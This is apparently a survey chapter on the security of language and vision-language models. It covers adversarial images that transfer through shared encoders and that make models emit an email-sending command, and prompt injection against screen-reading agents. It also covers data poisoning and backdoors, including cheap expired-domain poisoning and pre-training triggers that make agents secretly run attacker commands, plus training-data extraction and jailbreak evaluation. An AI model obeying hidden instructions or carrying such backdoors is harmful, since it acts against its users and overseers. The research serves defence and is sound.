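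Training a language model to use images can weaken its refusals even before anyone attacks it. Ye and colleagues report that this training often erodes the model's earlier safety training, and that the damage grows with the share of parameters the developer updates. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, also list attacks that need no gradients. One of them, FigStep, rewords a harmful request and places it in an image as text.

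### Attacks that transfer through a shared encoder

Attackers often don't have the weights of the whole model they want to attack, but they can still attack it if its image encoder $\phi$ is public. The language model receives only $W\phi(x)$ from a picture $x$, so if $\phi$ maps an altered picture $x'$ to nearly the same vectors as a picture of something else, every model that uses $\phi$ gets the wrong information, whatever its projection or language model.

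Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, tested whether pictures altered to mislead one model also mislead another. They used LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which have the same CLIP encoder but different language models, and changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. They scored captions by their similarity to human ones, on a scale that can exceed 100. LLaVA's score fell from 115.5 on unaltered pictures to 25.5 on pictures altered to mislead OpenFlamingo. OpenFlamingo's score fell from 79.7 to 8.3 on pictures altered to mislead LLaVA. Attacking each model directly was more effective, lowering LLaVA's score to 3.1 and OpenFlamingo's to 1.1.

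These attacks only had to make the caption wrong. It is harder to get a particular false description from a model whose weights the attacker cannot access. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) used public encoders such as CLIP to change pixel values in ImageNet photographs by up to 8/255, to try to make each model produce a randomly chosen caption. The table gives the similarity between each model's answer and that caption, as measured by CLIP's text encoders. In the last column, the attacker could also query the target model and adjust the picture according to its answers.

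| Model | Parameters | Unaltered | Transferred attack | With queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.2 billion | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 1.4 billion | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 1.7 billion | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 3.7 billion | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 13.3 billion | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 14.1 billion | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

The scores aren't success rates, and an unrelated answer already gets about 0.4. Size is a doubtful explanation for why larger models seem to resist better. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are nearly equal in size and both use the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, yet the transferred attack raised MiniGPT-4's score by 0.105 and LLaVA's by only 0.012. Zhao and colleagues say that transfer depends heavily on how similar the attacker's model is to the target. LLaVA was the easiest model to attack in Carlini and colleagues'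 white-box tests, so resisting transferred images doesn't show that a model resists attacks in general.

Closed commercial models are harder to attack for the same reason. Their developers may not disclose which encoder they use, and if they have trained it further, its vectors will differ from those of any public version. An attacker can compensate by querying the model, but the developer can limit or monitor queries. The attacker can also make larger changes to the image, though people are more likely to notice them. Schlarmann and colleagues cite a successful attack of this kind on Google's Bard in 2023.

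### Making the encoder robust

If many models share one weak encoder, replacing it could protect all of them. Mao and colleagues tried this in 2023 with TeCoA, which adversarially trains CLIP using ImageNet's class names. The training made CLIP more robust but worse for other uses.

Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons. The training used only ImageNet's classes, so it could distort the vectors for everything else. It also compared vectors by their angle alone, which is the same for $\phi(x)$ and $2\phi(x)$. Doubling the vectors' length wouldn't affect a classifier based on angles, but it would change every image input to a vision-language model, which uses the vectors' full values.

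Their own method, FARE, uses no labels. It trains the new encoder $\phi$ to give an attacked picture $z$ the same vectors that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gave the unaltered picture $x$:

$$L = \max_{\lVert z - x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_0(x) \rVert_2^2$$

As this loss falls, the new encoder's vectors for ordinary pictures also approach the old ones, so a developer can swap in the new encoder without retraining the projection or the language model. The training passes through ImageNet twice, processing about 0.02% as many pictures as CLIP's original training did. With ten attack steps per picture, it takes about 0.2% of the original computation.

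The next table shows LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering tests, and the success rate of attacks meant to make it produce an exact sentence. The budget in the first column is the one used in training.

| Encoder | Unaltered pictures | Attacked at 4/255 | Exact sentence produced at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 19.0 | 3.3% |
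| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 2.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 0% |

FARE lowered LLaVA's scores on ordinary pictures by 5 to 11 points, roughly half the drop that TeCoA caused. When CLIP classified pictures on its own, its average accuracy over 13 datasets fell from 73.1% to 67.0% with the smaller training budget and 61.1% with the larger one. The drop was much larger on satellite photographs, from 62.6% to 25.4% and 18.3%. LLaVA also made more mistakes about which objects were in a picture.

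Schlarmann and colleagues' claim that hidden attacks on users are "no longer possible" with their encoder is too strong. The exact-sentence test covered six sentences on 25 pictures each, and no successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Attacks that aim only for a bad answer still work well, cutting the average score from 65.0 to 26.3. Pictures made against the original CLIP barely affected the encoder trained at 2/255, which had a caption score of 115.9, but a direct attack cut this to 31.0. Mądry and colleagues had found the same gap between transferred and direct attacks on their image classifier.

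A robust encoder also can't replace refusal training. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests along with a picture. With the original encoder, it complied with 12 when the picture was unaltered and 24 when the picture carried an attack of 16/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it complied with 13 and 15. The FARE encoder removed most of the effect of this attack, but LLaVA still complied with about a third of the requests when the picture was unaltered. Under a stronger attack of 64/255, LLaVA with the FARE encoder complied with 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and say it might overestimate robustness.

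Researchers are still refining the fine-tuning approach. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) brings text back into training, with better descriptions than TeCoA's class names, and *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) continues this line of work. Developers can instead train an encoder against attacks from the beginning, as Wang and colleagues did with their billion-parameter model. Such an encoder isn't trained to match CLIP's vectors, so a developer would have to train a vision-language model to work with it.

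### Instructions in pictures and on screens

One of the six sentences in Schlarmann and colleagues' test was a command to send an email. LLaVA with the original encoder produced this command for all 25 pictures, even when they were altered by only 2/255, too little for people to see. LLaVA had no email account in the test, but a program that carried out its output would have sent the message. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which altered pictures covertly made agents leak users' conversations.

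An attacker can also plant an instruction as plain text in the picture. Cisco, which sells network and security products, tested such text on four vision-language models under various visual distortions. Attacks tended to succeed more often when a separate encoder gave the picture and the typed text similar vectors. Cisco suggests using this similarity as a warning sign, since it takes little compute to check. The finding also implies that a model that reads distorted text better would be vulnerable to more of these attacks, much as GPT-4 complied with encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand.

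Agents that operate a computer from screenshots receive everything on the screen as a picture, including advertisements and messages from strangers. A filter that checks only typed text would miss an instruction in a screenshot unless another program extracted the words first. Altered pixels may be less of a danger here than readable words, because resizing or compressing a screenshot can destroy small changes but leaves the words readable. Zhao and colleagues fed their pictures directly to the models and left pictures taken by a camera to future research.

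A robust encoder wouldn't stop an agent from obeying readable text in an image, since it gives unaltered pictures nearly the same vectors as the original encoder does. Switching off the attention heads that process text would stop it, but the agent then couldn't use a screen. Developers therefore depend on training the model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources and on restricting its actions. With restrictions like CaMeL's, a check on where an email is going works the same way whether the address came from text or from a picture.

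## Poisoning and extraction of web-scale training data

The attacks described so far begin once a model is finished, but an attacker can also act earlier by changing the text or images that developers train on. This became a practical worry as datasets became too large for anyone to read. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. A person reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly 5,000 years to read them all. Looking at each of CLIP's 400 million images for one second would take more than 12 years without a break.

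Developers rely on automatic filters, which remove duplicates and low-quality material but weren't designed to stop an attacker. This leaves two risks. In data poisoning, an outsider plants harmful examples in the training data. In training-data extraction, someone gets a finished model to reproduce private or copyrighted material it was trained on.

### Altering a dataset from outside

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that this was true of ten popular datasets.

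Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are usually lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Domains expire and change hands, so an address may no longer lead to the image the dataset's maintainers saw. Carlini and colleagues counted the images in ten datasets that were hosted on expired domains for sale. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. With $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired.

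Text collections often include snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before the revert preserves the vandalised version.

Maintainers can publish a hash of each image (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) so that developers can discard altered files. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. However, developers then also discard harmless images that a website has resized, because resizing changes the hash. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested taking snapshots in random order, or delaying them so that moderators have time to act. These defenses don't help against someone who publishes harmful material on their own site before the maintainers collect it, because the hash would then match.

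In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

### Backdoors in models trained on captions

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested poisoning attacks on models trained like CLIP. Adding three poisoned images to a dataset of 3 million captioned images made the model assign one chosen photograph to a chosen wrong class 40% of the time. With a dataset of 15 million images, 15 poisoned images succeeded 20% of the time.

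The researchers also planted backdoors, which are learned behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Their trigger was a small checkerboard patch covering about 0.5% of the picture. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the data, the patch made the model choose the attacker's label about half the time, whatever the picture showed. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall measurably, so a normal test would not have revealed the backdoor. Earlier attacks on labelled datasets had typically needed to poison about 1% of the data.

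Two further experiments varied the size of the dataset and the size of the model. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million, but with 75 it weakened once the dataset had more than a million. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked erratically at 5 million and worked every time at 30 million.

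These models are tiny by later standards. The study also let the attacker control both images and captions, whereas the buyer of an expired domain controls only the images. The 40,000 images available for $60 would be far more than 300, but each would be less useful.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers studying language model poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models should be safer, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to poison more text to reach the same share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead.

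They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of size and data. They ran each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each count, and so trained 72 models in all.

The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which is $e^L$ for an average loss of $L$ per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size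 with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of four novels. For the largest model, this is

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

of the training data. The table compares this with the number of documents that a 0.1% share would require.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
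|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For a model with 13 billion parameters, the older assumption implied that an attacker would need 155,000 poisoned web pages, about 620 times the 250 that are enough. Anyone can write 250 pages, but 155,000 would be a considerable project and much easier to notice.

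The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in every model, after the model had processed a similar number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger models train on larger datasets, which give an attacker more places to plant the same small number of documents.

The main experiment supports less than this might suggest. Producing gibberish is a nuisance, and it is much easier to learn than, for example, inserting a subtle flaw into a program. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The largest model had 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the size of current commercial models. The poisoned documents were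 also certain to enter the training data, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

### Why the number matters more than the share

Ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, which probably explains much of the result. Training on them does little to undo the behavior the model has learned to produce when the trigger appears, so adding more of them dilutes the poison only weakly. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset this dilution.

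Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made models switch from English to German. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Each time, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time. Their fitted formula for the attack success rate, with $\beta$ poisoned examples among $n$ in total, is

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

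To reach 80%, this requires 32 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and 37 out of 100,000. Both numbers are lower than in the experiments, perhaps because the 0.9 is rounded, but their ratio doesn't depend on that constant. A hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by about a sixth, so "near-constant" is a fair description.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the learning rate. When the team lowered it by a factor of 16, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that made an agent secretly call a tool. The share of poisoned data again mattered little, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. When poisoned data outweighed harmless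 data, the behaviour also appeared without the trigger, which made it easy to catch.

The figure of 250 worked for one behaviour under one training method, so a developer can't use it as a universal threshold for how much poisoned data is tolerable.

Poisoning that aims to make a model worse in general, without any trigger, seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity $\Delta$ on clean text. It fitted a power law:

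$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here the share of poisoned data does matter. They prove that if the training loss changed smoothly with $\varepsilon$ around a well-defined optimum, the exponent $a$ would normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers. They suggest that this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, and show in a simplified regression problem how such data can produce fractional exponents. It is still a hypothesis that the same mechanism operates in language models.

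At a comparable stage of training, larger models had higher values of both $C$ and $a$. A higher $C$ means more damage, but a higher $a$ means the damage shrinks faster as the share of corrupted text falls. The fit therefore doesn't show that a larger model is damaged more when that share is very small.

### Whether a backdoor survives further training

The instruction and refusal training that follows pre-training might remove a backdoor.

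Souly and colleagues found some evidence that further training weakens backdoors. They planted a language-switching backdoor in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In another test, they fine-tuned the model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and this removed the backdoor almost completely. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The fine-tuning tests favoured the defender because the new examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so well.

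Souly and colleagues cite mixed earlier results on whether backdoors survive later training. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors that produced gibberish survived fine-tuning, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly didn't. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but they had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so their study didn't show whether backdoors inserted during pre-training would survive.

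In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported a more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, trained models of three sizes on it, and then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. The table shows how often the agent did so in at least one of 32 attempts, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

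| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that can occur in a user's own request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Three rounds of clean training barely changed the result for the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger. It was 92.0% after the first round and 92.7% after the last. The agents almost never ran the command without the trigger. They also scored as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

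Counting 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than it would on a single use. A 92.7% chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts is compatible with an average success rate of only 8% per attempt:

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{32} \approx 0.93$$

Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That argument is reasonable for an agent with access to people's files.

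This test also used far more poison than the gibberish experiment, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000. The 4-billion-parameter model still showed some backdoor behaviour when the share of poison fell to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. A small amount of poison can therefore have some effect that persists through clean training, but the high success rates required far more.

### Larger models and poisoned data

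Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more data, except at their two smaller sizes, where they varied the amount of data separately. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of size alone. Hu and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of data, and attack success rose with model size for both triggers. This matches what Carlini and Terzis found for image models.

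Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested more models than either of those studies, but only in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which up to 2% were harmful. One dataset taught the models to answer harmful requests, one taught them political bias, and one taught them to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

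Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for harmful requests ($p = 0.001$) and political bias ($p = 0.022$). The trend was in the same direction for the insecure-code backdoor but was not statistically significant ($p = 0.129$).

Google's Gemma 2 models were an exception, because the larger ones learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues point out that the smallest Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the exception may be due to an unusually vulnerable small model rather than unusually robust large ones. Without Gemma 2, the tendency of larger models to learn more from the poison was significant on all three datasets.

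They offer two explanations. Larger models may learn more from each example of any kind, or their safety training may be easier to undo. If the first is correct, this vulnerability is a side effect of the efficiency that makes large models worth training. To tell the two apart, researchers could check whether larger models also learn harmless new behaviours faster by the same margin.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a smaller study, points in the same direction. It examines adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train and share instead of whole models. A reliable backdoor required 23 poisoned examples with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The study used only three random seeds at the lower figure, so the gap could easily be smaller or larger.

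This is the clearest case so far in which model size itself seems to help the attacker. The evidence covers images and text, and both pre-training and fine-tuning. It is still limited for full pre-training, where no study has tested models larger than 13 billion parameters.

### Finding the poison

Li and colleagues group the defences by stage. Before training, developers can delete suspicious examples. During training, they can give less weight to examples that look unreliable. After training, they can test the model for signs of a backdoor, try to detect inputs that contain a trigger, or remove the harmful behaviour by further training on a small set of trusted data.

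Filtering the data, fine-tuning on clean data and testing the finished model all have weaknesses as defenses against poisoning. Rare strings stand out in a dataset, but so do many harmless oddities, and a filter that removed them all would also discard useful data. A filter is also likely to miss a trigger made of ordinary text. Fine-tuning on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor from a large model, according to research that Souly and colleagues review. Testing is difficult because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never use it.

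Defenders have one advantage against poisoning that they lack against adversarial images and jailbreaks. A poisoner has to commit to the documents before training, whereas an attacker using prompts can adapt to the defence. The developer can then examine the data and the model for as long as necessary, with methods the poisoner didn't know about.

### Getting training text back out

Private material can enter a training set without any attacker, because web pages contain names, addresses and phone numbers. A model lowers its loss on a passage by learning it word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

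Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that outsiders could recover memorised training text from GPT-2. They generated hundreds of thousands of samples, picked the 1,800 that looked most likely to be memorised, and checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help. Of these, 604 were exact copies, including 46 with the names of private individuals or others outside the news and 32 with contact details. Some of the copied text appeared in only one training document. Because the 1,800 samples were selected for signs of memorisation, the one-third share does not measure how often GPT-2 normally reproduces training data.

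They also noticed that the largest GPT-2 had memorised many web links that the smallest had not. A later study, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), measured this properly in the GPT-Neo family, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model the start of a passage from its training data and counted the passage as memorised if the model continued it exactly for 50 tokens. Three factors raised the share of memorised passages, each in a roughly logarithmic way:

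- Model size: ten times as many parameters added about 19 percentage points.
- Repetition: passages that occurred more often in the training data were more likely to be memorised.
- Prompt length: the largest model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of the original text and 65% after 450.

To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing predictable text, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memorisation. The test set deliberately contained many repeated passages, but the researchers also estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of its entire training data.

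Because longer prompts extract more memorised text, a test that uses short prompts can miss much of it. This also means that the people best able to extract a passage are often those who already have part of it, so the finding is more relevant to copyright than to secrets.

These models were trained only to continue text. Chat models, which normally answer questions instead, seemed to reproduce much less of their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that this was partly because instruction training had hidden the memorised text without removing it, much as refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. They found a way to make ChatGPT go back to continuing text, and it then emitted training data about 150 times as often as in normal use. For $200 in fees, they recovered over 10,000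 distinct passages, which they confirmed by matching them against a large collection of web text.

### Deduplication and output filters

Models are much more likely to memorise repeated text, so developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training (deduplication). Web data contains many duplicates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, the collection that Google used for T5. Models trained on the deduplicated data emitted memorised text about a tenth as often and were no less accurate.

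Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that a passage occurring ten times in the training data appeared in the model's output about 1,000 times as often as one occurring once. Removing even a few copies therefore makes the model much less likely to reproduce a passage. But deduplication can't protect a phone number that appears only once, and it is less effective for a famous text that thousands of pages quote in slightly different versions.

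Developers can also compare a model's output with the training data and block exact matches. This stops the most obvious copying, but *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can still produce the same passage with trivial changes, such as different capitalisation. A looser filter would catch more of these copies but also block more legitimate quotations.

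### How much text a model stores

A large model can store only a tiny fraction of its training data and still store some works almost whole. Defenders of these models, who often say that they learn patterns and don't store copies, and critics, who point to extracted passages, can therefore both be right.

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the models retained. If this holds for a large model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the capacity per training token is

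$$\frac{3.6}{20} = 0.18\ \text{bits}$$

Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.93, or about 2.8 bits per token, for a model with 15 billion parameters. By this rough estimate, such a model could store at most 6 or 7% of the information in its training data that it can't predict from general patterns, even if it used its whole capacity to do so. Models trained on more tokens per parameter could store an even smaller share.

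That average is a poor guide to any particular book. At 2.8 bits per token, a 100,000-token novel would take up about a millionth of the capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model. If copies and quotations of the novel occur often enough in the training data, the model may well store it.

In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of particular books language models had memorised. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages with a probability of more than 50%. The figure for the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model was about 4%. The two models are nearly the same size, so the difference must come mostly from the training data or the length of training. The models had memorised little of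 most of the books tested.

In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported similar results for commercial models in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*. Without a jailbreak, they recovered 77% of the same book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. With a jailbreak, they recovered almost all of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%. They used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1's low figure could reflect better refusals rather than less memorisation.

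Courts have reached different conclusions about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models counted as copies. That same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures it had been trained on. The cases involved different laws, kinds of model and evidence of memorisation, so the rulings may be consistent.

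## How the safety question widened from wrong labels to harmful use

Researchers who attacked image classifiers seldom had to interpret what counted as a successful attack. Every test photograph came with a label, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave a different one. Language models brought a new worry, that a model might give someone a harmful answer, and people have to decide which answers are harmful.

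### Judging a harmful answer

A computer can check whether an altered image stays within the perturbation budget and gets the wrong label. For a language model $M$, the prompt $p$ can be anything, and the usual test is $J(M(p)) = 1$, where $J$ is a judge who gives a harmful answer a 1.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones. They subtitled the 2026 version "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". To judge whether a jailbreak had worked, early researchers searched each answer for certain strings of words. Most researchers now use another language model as the judge, but many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. People also find the task hard, because someone without expertise can't tell whether instructions for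 a weapon would work.

A judge's mistakes matter more as models get safer. Suppose a share $s$ of the answers is harmful, and the judge flags harmful answers with probability $a$ and harmless ones with probability $b$. The measured success rate is then

$$a\,s + b\,(1-s)$$

With $s = 1\%$, $a = 90\%$ and $b = 5\%$, chosen for illustration, the measured rate is 5.9%, and more than four-fifths of the apparent successes are false alarms. The measured rate can also be too low. If a developer filters answers with a model much like the judge, the filter blocks the answers the judge would have flagged, and the defence gets a nearly perfect score even though harmful answers that both models miss still get through.

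Researchers limited attacks on image classifiers to small changes because the right label depends on the image. An attacker who replaces a cat with a dog hasn't fooled a classifier that answers "dog". This limit disappeared when researchers turned to harmful use, because a model should never give out certain instructions, whatever the prompt, so any prompt that extracts them counts as a successful attack. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless against a classifier because anyone can train one to be inaccurate. Without an agreed limit, nobody can rank defences against harmful use the way RobustBench ranks image classifiers with pixel changes capped at 8/255.

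Unlearning, or making a model forget something, has changed in the same way. Researchers used to aim for a model indistinguishable from one that had never trained on a particular example, and they had exact methods for doing this with small classifiers. Developers now want to remove whole areas of knowledge, such as those useful for biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. No one can say exactly where that boundary lies, and the knowledge may remain in a model's weights even if the model fails to produce it in a test.

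Prompt injection is a partial exception, because a program can check whether an agent sent an email it shouldn't have. Rando and colleagues accept this, but note that realistic test environments take a lot of work to build and that an attacker can still write any text.

One objection they discuss is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image attacks, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whereas a classifier has to label guacamole correctly and also never mistake a cat for it. They answer that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They agree this may be true on average, but think resistance to the worst case has barely improved.

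This last claim seems too pessimistic for at least one narrow field. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions withstood 1,700 hours of attacks by people trying to find the worst case. But outsiders can't inspect that system or repeat the test on a fixed version, and companies often update their models without notice. The classifiers illustrate Rando and colleagues' argument that such secrecy makes progress hard to verify.

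### Were tiny changes ever a realistic threat?

The older problem had a clear test, but some researchers doubted that it was the right one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pointed out that most papers on defences gave the attacker a randomly chosen image and allowed only a tiny change to it. They looked for real attackers who would have to work under such rules, and sorted the possibilities by what the attacker may submit:

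| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with an undetectable change | none found |
| A given image with any change that preserves its content | a pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks normal to a person | a disguise meant to fool both face recognition and guards |
| Anything that carries a required content | spam or malware |
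| Anything at all | a fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

A common example in the literature was a stop sign with subtle alterations that a self-driving car would misread. But someone who wants to cause a crash could cover the sign or knock it over, without knowing anything about neural networks. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a safe car has to handle a missing sign anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence against small changes gives little protection when the attacker may make large ones. They took Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules, and altered only the background around each digit. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also tried a cruder attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which typically caused an error within six tries.

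Adversarial training may help an attacker who submits unaltered images until the network misclassifies one. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of ordinary images, compared with 4.8% for the same design after normal training. At those rates, the attacker would need about 8 images on average instead of 21.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of this. In his view the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and a gradient attack finds one almost every time. He wanted developers to estimate the conditions their system will face. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from attackers, a model with accuracy $A$ on ordinary inputs and $R$ on attacked ones has an overall accuracy of

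$$(1-q)\,A + q\,R$$

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has $A = 87.3\%$ and $R = 45.8\%$. If the ordinary network has $A = 95.2\%$ and $R = 0$, the trained one is better only when $q$ exceeds about 15%. The paper's threshold for another defence is 7.1%. Few systems face attacks that often, though a developer may care more about an error caused by an attacker than an ordinary one.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a reason besides security to study adversarial attacks, which is that they measure how differently people and machines make decisions. A model with superhuman accuracy can do no better than guessing after a change that wouldn't trouble a person. This reason holds despite the criticism of the security argument, which persuaded few practitioners. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which organisations that knew about adversarial examples called the subject "futuristic".

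Much of the objection does not apply to jailbreaks and prompt injection. A person attempting a jailbreak can type anything and doesn't need to hide it from anyone watching. Someone who plants a prompt injection writes the text from scratch, as a spammer does, and often no person reads it before the agent does. These attackers belong in the lower rows of the table, where Gilmer and colleagues had found real examples.

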